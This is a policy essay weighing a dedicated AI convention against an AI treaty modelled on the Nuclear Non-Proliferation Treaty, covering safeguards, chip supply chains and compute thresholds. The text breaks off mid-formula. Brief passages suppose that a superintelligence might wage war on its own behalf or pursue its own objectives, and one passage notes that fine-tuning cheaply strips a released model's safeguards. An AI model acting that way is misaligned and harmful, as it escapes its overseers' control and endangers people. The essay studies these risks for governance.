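# A dedicated AI convention or a treaty on the nonproliferation model

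## What are the two kinds of treaty, and what is the dispute?

A treaty is a written agreement that creates duties between states under international law. States have used treaties to restrict nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and over the past decade researchers and diplomats have proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI). The two most common models are a nonproliferation-style treaty and a dedicated AI convention. A nonproliferation-style treaty limits who may hold a dangerous technology, checks compliance by inspection and offers access to peaceful uses in return. It is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. A dedicated AI convention is a treaty on AI with obligations drafted specifically for it. "Convention" here means a treaty that is open to many states and binds only those that consent to it.

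Both ideas had prominent backers in autumn 2026. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common legal framework in his UN address. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported both speeches. A framework convention sets aims, principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, usually protocols. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, meanwhile, called in Foreign Affairs for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty". The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes his call and argues against it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, describes comparisons between AI and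 nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press.

### How states make a treaty

States make treaties in much the same way whatever the subject. Their representatives negotiate a text and adopt it by vote or by consensus. A single state can block the text if adoption requires consensus, while a majority can adopt a text by vote even if the outvoted states never join it.

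A state then signs the treaty. Signing signals support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the treaty's own duties apply only after the state ratifies it, which means accepting it as binding. Ratification often requires the approval of a national parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve.

Even states that have ratified a treaty have no duties under it until it enters into force, which usually happens after a set number of ratifications. Negotiators choose that number. A low threshold lets the treaty take effect early, but with few members. A demanding one protects states from being bound while their rivals are not, but the treaty may never take effect. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, for example, requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

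A state can limit its commitment in two other ways. It can make a reservation when it signs or ratifies, if the treaty permits, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. It can also withdraw, which ends its membership, normally after a period of notice.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is newer than the NPT, shows that a treaty can go through these steps without binding the states it mainly targets. A UN conference adopted it by vote in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification. It permits no reservations and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. By the first review conference, in 2026, 75 countries had ratified it. Another 26 that had only signed attended, along with 46 observers, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all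 weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. None of them has consented to the treaty, so it places no legal limit on any existing warhead.

A voluntary declaration needs no ratification and creates no legal duty. A state that ignores one risks its reputation and perhaps some goodwill, whereas a state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law, and the other parties may claim redress or, after a serious breach, suspend their own performance. Precise wording does not make a declaration binding. In 2015 a UN expert group produced eleven norms of state conduct in cyberspace, some of them quite specific, such as leaving critical infrastructure alone. States reaffirmed them in 2021, but they remain voluntary, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts. A binding treaty can still require very little, because its legal force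 is separate from its depth, meaning how far it requires states to change what they would otherwise do.

Most international texts on AI so far are voluntary. Examples in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, include recommendations by the OECD and UNESCO and the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. One exception they give is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A law journal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), calls it the first global binding treaty on AI. In September 2026, more than twenty countries and the European Union joined a non-binding declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for binding government oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

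Rules other than a binding treaty can also be worth having. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard blames part of the deadlock over autonomous weapons on governments arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty, as if no other kind of rule were available.

### What "nonproliferation-style" can mean

People who want nonproliferation rules for AI may have quite different instruments in mind, and the differences affect which objections apply.

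Some would extend an existing weapons treaty to cover AI. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Technologie, IA et normes mondiales* (2022) suggested taking automated weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The nonproliferation label fits that treaty only loosely, since it mostly governs how states use weapons rather than who may own them. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN's debate to 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised the question of weapons that target people automatically.

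An existing treaty comes with members and a meeting schedule, but also with its old decision rule. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries pressed in Geneva for quick adoption of binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the forum needs every member's agreement, and arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the result was two more years for proposals, which may be binding or optional.

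The NPT itself could also be extended to cover some uses of AI. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that it must evolve to survive the age of AI, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). He was concerned about human control over nuclear weapons. An NPT revised to address that concern could cover AI in nuclear command systems, but it would cover almost no other AI.

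Copying the NPT's design into a new text is a larger undertaking. For AI, it might mean limits on who may train the most capable systems, inspectors in data centres, and a share of the benefits for countries that agree not to train them. Mallaby's phrase suggests such a design, but in the lines the Washington Free Beacon quotes, he asks Washington to "negotiate joint safety principles with China and other powers", which is much looser than inspection. "An NPT for AI" can be shorthand for serious talks between great powers, without referring to any particular treaty design.

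The most modest course is to borrow single clauses from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and related agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to earlier nonproliferation agreements in its preamble. It was published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues for halting work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work). The draft makes verification, or checking whether parties comply, a condition of the treaty's stability, and it promises to preserve access to the benefits of AI. However, its central aim is to stop AI capabilities from advancing, while the NPT never tried to stop nuclear technology as such. The Indian Express article also borrows selectively, proposing inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only for the most capable systems and relying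 on national law and incident reporting for much of the rest.

An argument against one of these courses may not apply to the others. The deadlock in Geneva is a reason not to put AI weapons into a forum that works by consensus, but it has no bearing on a new treaty negotiated elsewhere. The Washington Free Beacon objects that four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the NPT. That objection, if it is a good one, is a much stronger argument against reproducing the whole bargain than against reusing a well-made inspection clause.

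### Subject and design

Much of the dispute comes from confusing a treaty's subject with its design. The subject may be AI or something wider, such as weapons or dangerous technology in general. The design is how the treaty changes behaviour, through bans, licences, inspections, rewards or later protocols. An AI equivalent of the NPT would be a nonproliferation-style treaty about AI, and if its drafters fitted the obligations to AI, it would also be a dedicated AI convention. Mallaby and Balakrishnan both want agreements about AI, so any differences between their proposals are about design.

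Nuclear history also includes designs other than the NPT's. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares a nonproliferation regime and a regime based on verification with an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers preferred in the early nuclear years. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible for AI. Villalobos and Maas find that most proposals for new AI institutions rest on light analogies and omit the details of treaty design, so states risk imitating an institution that does not suit the problem.

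An early proposal by Elias Carayannis and John Draper shows that a treaty on a new subject can copy the design of an older one. The proposal grew out of Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020). Draper feared that a state might use a superintelligence to wage war for world domination, or that the system might wage such a war for itself. He proposed a general treaty against war, with AI as one reason for it among others. Carayannis and Draper later proposed a Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention alongside the peace treaty. Its parties would promise never to develop, stockpile or acquire cyberweapons or weapons based on human-level or superhuman AI. The draft has fifteen articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and its main undertaking repeats that convention's formula with the weapons changed.

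Carayannis and Draper base their case for the peace treaty partly on research into why Britain and the United States ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which found a mixture of self-interest and concern for standing among other states. This is reasonable evidence about how governments behave. They also suggest that a superintelligence might respect the treaty as a sign of what humanity wants, but their only support for this is an analogy with governments.

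The main proposals sort as follows.

| Proposal | Subject | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Mallaby's "AI equivalent" of the NPT | AI | The NPT's, at least by name |
| Singapore's UN framework convention | AI | Principles and institutions first, details later |
| Draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It | AI | A halt to capability advances, with some clauses on nonproliferation lines |
| Carayannis and Draper's convention | Cyberweapons and AI weapons | A weapons ban on the model of the Biological Weapons Convention |
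| Carayannis and Draper's peace treaty | War in general | A pledge against war, with an optional protocol on civil conflicts |
| Autonomous weapons rules in Geneva | Conventional weapons | An existing treaty, extended by consensus |

### The case for a dedicated convention

Since a copy of the NPT could also have AI as its subject, the defenders of a dedicated convention need to claim more than that AI should appear in the title. Their claim is that negotiators should work out the obligations from the features of AI, and take over nuclear clauses only where these fit. The case has four premises:

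1. International law works better when states write it for a specific problem.
2. AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter to treaty design.
3. States can draft an AI treaty that fits those differences.
4. Enough states would join it.

The sections below test each premise separately, because each can fail independently. If AI and nuclear technology were alike in the relevant respects, for example, the NPT's design might serve AI well enough. If they differ so much that nobody can write workable rules for AI, those differences rule out a dedicated convention as well as a treaty modeled on the NPT.

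Autonomous weapons are the usual example of why specific rules might work better. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) points out that the laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but contain no sufficiently specific standard for a weapon that selects its own target. A law review essay, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), adds that focusing on a discrete problem may make agreement easier by narrowing what countries have to negotiate over. This argument does not clearly support a single AI convention, because the essay recommends targeted regimes for separate problems, such as armed conflict, and "AI" may be too broad to count as one problem.

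A *Foreign Affairs* article, translated into Russian by Minval Politika, stresses that nuclear materials are easier to track than the components of AI, that private companies rather than states build most AI, and that AI reaches into nearly every part of the economy. The first two points affect what inspectors could count and whom a treaty must regulate. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds a more speculative difference, that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives, while a nuclear weapon remains a tool. Anyone who accepts that view has a reason to reject the NPT's bargain outright, since a few licensed holders would be no safer than many, so the essay calls for a prohibition.

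It is harder to judge in advance whether states can draft a treaty that fits. Blanchard notes that after more than a decade of UN talks, states have yet to agree fully on what an autonomous weapon is. That term is narrower than AI. Villalobos and Maas are more hopeful. They favour a broad framework convention that also contains specific obligations on the issues where states already agree, and they concede that without such obligations it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions.

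The nuclear ban treaty's 75 ratifications show that "enough states" depends on which states join, not just how many. *Global, selective, or both?*, a paper on cooperation in AI governance, argues that only global agreements help against arms races, because a single country that starts to develop AI-powered weapons gives the others a reason to follow. By that reasoning, participation matters most from the states with the most advanced systems. Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration of September 2026, although it asked only for a signature and created no legal duty.

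## How does the nuclear nonproliferation regime work, and why do some want to copy it for AI?

The states that mattered most eventually joined the NPT. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ratified it in the middle of the Cold War, and France and China followed in 1992. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors, a group of exporting countries, and the promises and threats of the great powers support the treaty, and specialists call the whole arrangement the nonproliferation regime.

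### The treaty's bargain

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines the first group as states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to disarm to join.

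Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state make them. It sets no limit on their own arsenals. In Article II, the other members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III requires every non-nuclear member to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The accounting and inspections that check compliance with these agreements are called safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered some civilian sites. Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply to the material.

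The reward for members is in Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to share equipment and knowledge. Many governments read this right as covering uranium enrichment and the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that a state can therefore come very close to having a weapon without breaking any rule.

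Article VI obliges all members to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes bringing such negotiations to a conclusion, but no court can make the five nuclear-weapon states do so.

Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. The same article gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years. When the members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up their chance to refuse renewal if disarmament stalled.

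These duties depend on one another politically. *A Broken Bargain*, an analysis by the think tank BASIC, describes non-nuclear states as accepting their restrictions on the understanding that the nuclear states pursue disarmament. It also gives a second motive, that each non-nuclear state is more secure when its neighbours give up the nuclear option too. Regional treaties reinforce this mutual restraint. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, for instance, eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from the region.

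### How inspectors check

IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and the operator of each plant records what comes in and what goes out. At intervals the operator measures what is physically there, and inspectors check those measurements by counting and weighing items and taking samples. They then compare the books with the stock:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

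Suppose a plant starts the period with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. Its books show 520. If inspectors find 518, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kilograms. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount a state would need for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

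Nuclear material is harder to account for at larger plants, because the same percentage error covers more material. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.

An audit of declared nuclear material can miss undeclared material. Iraq, an NPT member since 1969, accepted inspections through the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, so a state can decline it and still be in good standing under the NPT. Asterisk reported that 140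 states had accepted it.

The IAEA has no power to punish. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report the state to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto the response.

### Suppliers, protectors and threats

India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a gap in the export rules. India was not an NPT member, and it had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under safeguards, and they began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, which set common guidelines by consensus and write them into national law.

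The Suppliers Group adds to the treaty by controlling dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, which have ordinary uses but are also needed for a bomb programme. Since 1992 its members have also generally refused nuclear sales to any non-nuclear state that does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whether or not the buyer belongs to the NPT. They made an exception for India in 2008, at the United States' urging. The group has no treaty of its own and works through voluntary guidelines, which are one of the more effective parts of the regime.

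Security guarantees reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did not build their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional. Other states risked sanctions or attack if they sought nuclear weapons. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

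The Washington Free Beacon article gives American power most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering the bomb because they doubt American protection. Robichaud sees guarantees, controls and threats as reinforcing one another, but suspects that a shared norm mattered more. The NPT helped establish this norm, under which most governments came to see little value in nuclear weapons. We can't know for certain how much the treaty itself contributed, but both accounts imply that a government that copied its text for AI would copy only part of what kept the number of nuclear states low.

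### The regime's record

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries likely to acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The study forecast that many more would follow as costs fell. A later survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

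Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine states with nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. McNamara's study was right about four of the eight states it named, since China, Israel, India and South Africa all eventually built weapons, but the larger wave of new nuclear states never came. Of the four that abstained, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies, which fits the explanation that security guarantees kept states from building weapons. Sweden does not fit it, because it was neutral.

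Several states gave up weapons or serious programmes. South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built and joined the NPT in 1991. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes and joined the treaty in the 1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. That exchange has looked worse since Russia invaded Ukraine, because Russia was one of the states that gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994.

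North Korea is the only non-nuclear member of the NPT that went on to build an arsenal. The Free Beacon objects that four more states got the bomb after the treaty, which must mean India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The objection is weak because Israel had built a weapon by 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. But the near-perfect record among members also makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because the states most determined to have the bomb could stay out.

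North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. It revived the notice in January 2003, claiming that it had only one day left to wait, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had caught the false declaration, but enforcement failed to keep North Korea from getting a weapon. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, which probably explains why *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190 parties while the UN counts 191.

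The nuclear states have not fulfilled the disarmament duty either. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union together held 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War. In January 2025, all nine nuclear states together held 12,241 warheads, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The two largest nuclear powers have thus cut their arsenals by roughly four-fifths, mostly through bilateral deals and unilateral decisions. The last of those deals, New START, expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

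### The 2026 Review Conference and Iran

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft forward for adoption. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the impasse largely to one sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

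Chatham House doubts the conference would have succeeded even without the quarrel over Iran. The five nuclear-weapon states had already forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. Viet then sought agreement on better review procedures alone, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Negotiators also dropped a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, the issue on which Guterres had asked for the treaty to be adapted to AI.

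None of this changes anyone's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed afterwards. But it made non-nuclear states less willing to keep supporting the bargain, and that damage did not fade quickly. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The next conference is due in 2031.

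In Iran, the safeguards had partly stopped working by the time of the conference. The IAEA's Board had found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in 2025, and Iran's delegate told the conference that the two had begun a second war against it on 28 February 2026. In May, Washington accused Tehran of refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. If inspectors cannot measure the closing stock of nuclear material, they cannot complete the accounting that safeguards depend on.

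Governments can draw opposite lessons from this. The United States calls Iran a prolific violator that held the other members hostage. Iran replies that two nuclear-armed states attacked the safeguarded facilities of a non-nuclear member. A government deciding whether to open its sensitive sites, nuclear or otherwise, to inspectors could reasonably worry about both violations by other members and attacks on inspected sites.

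### Why copy it anyway?

The case for copying the regime is that, even if it is imperfect, it gives negotiators advantages they would lack if they started from scratch. States have argued over the NPT's wording for more than half a century, so drafters who reuse it know where it is strong and where it has loopholes. The IAEA is a working model of an agency with inspectors, a governing board and a route to the Security Council. Nearly every government also already accepts that some technologies are too dangerous to spread freely.

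The early NPT was also weak. France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out, and Robichaud likens the treaty of those years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". It took governments about three decades, and shocks such as India's test and the discovery in Iraq, to build a stronger regime. He concludes that people working on AI should not despair if the first rules look feeble. That is encouraging only if there is enough time to strengthen the rules as AI develops.

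Rivals also built the regime together, which is probably the most attractive precedent for AI. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union supported nonproliferation and set up hotlines while competing for nuclear dominance and reactor sales. Before the treaty's 1985 Review Conference, even with arsenals near their Cold War height, the two governments set aside their disputes and helped produce a consensus.

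That cooperation depended on conditions that did not exist in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including one by Boudreaux and colleagues that compares the plan with the NPT. On their account, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping newcomers out. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability between them would look like.

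Fear also helped make nuclear agreements possible. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which defends the NPT and credits it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states, believes that the political conditions behind the treaty no longer exist and that its institutions would be extraordinarily hard to rebuild. This is a good reason to keep the NPT, but it also suggests that a similar treaty for AI would be harder to get.

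### Who would copy what

Mallaby's proposal aims to keep dangerous systems away from newcomers. He fears that less advanced laboratories will build automated hacking tools on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that nobody will then be able to stop their use. He had earlier made a related argument in the New York Times after a trip to China. According to The Wire China, he argued in that piece that American export controls on AI chips have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as the superpowers did over nuclear weapons. Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* summarizes his position as scrapping the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors.

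He would therefore copy the understanding between leading powers behind Articles I and II, and give up a supplier control in exchange. It is less clear how he would persuade the countries it would restrict, which the NPT needed Articles IV and VI to do. The Free Beacon objects that his plan comes too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a tool of this kind against Taiwanese government websites. That attack weakens his plan, which depends on nobody having such tools yet, though some later restrictions could still be useful.

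In the Oxford Martin paper that compares three possible regimes for AI, Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors use the label "NPT+" for nonproliferation combined with norms on how the states that hold a technology may use it. In nuclear history, the taboo against using the bomb was such a norm. Emery-Xu and co-authors treat NPT+ as the multilateral option with the best historical precedent, but they don't assume it would be enough for AI. They also revive the idea of international control from the years of the Baruch Plan. They acknowledge, and Hatz highlights, that a club of advanced states may deepen the divide between members and non-members, which is also a long-standing complaint about the NPT.

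Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the Eisenhower administration shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate frontier AI development at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together limit outside states' access to essential inputs, above all advanced chips. The benefit sharing corresponds to Article IV of the NPT, and the restrictions resemble the work of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The domestic regulation has no real counterpart in the NPT, which leaves the five recognised nuclear-weapon states free to develop their own weapons. Atoms for Peace is also a warning because, according to Robichaud, it helped speed up the spread of facilities capable of making bomb fuel.

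Other proposals would copy only the inspectorate. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, this international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, alongside a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

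The real IAEA has much less power than this. It checks whether states have diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its safety standards are generally advisory, and national regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and shut them down. Robichaud adds that IAEA inspectors know which activities to look for, but experts do not yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe. An authority that could restrict what a company deploys would be closer to the body the Baruch Plan proposed than to any that nuclear states have accepted.

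## Do the conditions that nonproliferation depends on hold for AI?

An AI treaty that copied the NPT's design would need conditions similar to those that helped nuclear nonproliferation. IAEA inspectors know what to look for because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave traces. It also helped that a country could run reactors without making bomb material, that it either had a bomb or did not, that it could not earn much money by owning one, and that governments rather than companies built the arsenals.

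Three critiques argue that most of the conditions nonproliferation depends on do not hold for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London institute Chatham House, that governments would find software difficult or impossible to contain. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is too widely useful, too easy to obtain and too gradual in its effects for nuclear-style control. In *On Treaties, Nuclear Weapons, and AI* (2025), the pseudonymous LessWrong user DAL grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, a danger the other critics consider unproven, and asks whether a treaty could prevent it.

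### A scarce input that suppliers can withhold

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material for energy and refuse it to anyone who wants weapons. A cartel works only if buyers can't get its goods elsewhere, so the goods have to be "excludable", meaning that their owners can keep others from getting them. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, but Horowitz and Kahn think no ingredient of AI is.

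Of AI's inputs, computing power is the nearest candidate for control. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but advanced AI also needs specialised chips, which have to be manufactured. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats the dependence of AI and nuclear weapons on finite physical inputs as the main similarity that could help with control.

Very few companies can make AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, so the chip supply chain is narrower in this respect. The paper concludes that governments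 could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and could halt production in the worst case. However, it assesses only technical feasibility, not the commercial and political consequences of stopping an industry.

In mid-2025, Horowitz and Kahn expected the bottleneck to ease. They pointed to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and to the incentive that export controls give Chinese firms to develop substitutes. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still thought a secret factory for frontier chips was infeasible because it would be too large and complex, and they expected this to remain true for some years. AI has a scarce input for now, but the scarcity may be temporary, whereas nuclear bombs have needed the same materials since 1945.

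Trained models are much harder to withhold than chips. Klyman and Piliero observe that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, while anyone can copy a released model. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little further on new data. According to Hatz's review, even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, concede that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model. Chip controls can limit who trains the next frontier system, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. This is a particular problem for Mallaby's plan, because the hacking tools he fears would run on open-weight models.

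### A line between peaceful and dangerous uses

Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and many of its military uses, such as decision support, are not weapons. A state that renounces nuclear weapons gives up little else, but one that renounced a whole class of AI systems might also lose advances in medicine and software.

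Klyman and Piliero argue that a single AI system can have both peaceful and harmful uses, with no separate "mode" for the harmful ones. A model that helps scientists develop drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a program that writes business emails can also write disinformation. By contrast, a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, two processes that Klyman and Piliero say have no peaceful purpose.

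The line between civilian and military uses of nuclear material is less clear than that account suggests. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for its power industry, and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line lay. States settled these disagreements through technical, legal and political negotiation, and adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment programme fits her account. If she is right, states may still be able to agree on a line for AI, even though there is no natural one.

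Negotiators would need some visible feature to define which AI systems a treaty restricts. Hickey, whose work is included in Hatz's review, draws this lesson from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Hickey argues that permitted and restricted AI systems will have to be easier for inspectors to tell apart than they are now.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hardware limit that would separate training from everyday use. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections between a group and the outside. Each group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could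 physically check compliance, but the rule would not prevent hostile use, because the same chips could run a model for a hospital or for a hacker.

### A clear threshold of possession

Even a crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn call the bomb's value binary, and contrast it with technologies such as engines and aircraft carriers, whose value rises gradually with performance. They place AI in the gradual group, though they allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. DAL adds that nobody builds a bomb by accident while working on something else, whereas AI developers do not know whether a dangerous threshold exists or where it lies, so they could cross one unintentionally.

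Proposals for AI treaties often set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, and regulate any training run that exceeds it. The threshold resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium. But Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, argues that a significant quantity of compute will keep changing, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations.

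The size of the effect is easy to calculate:

Compute needed later = compute needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(number of years)

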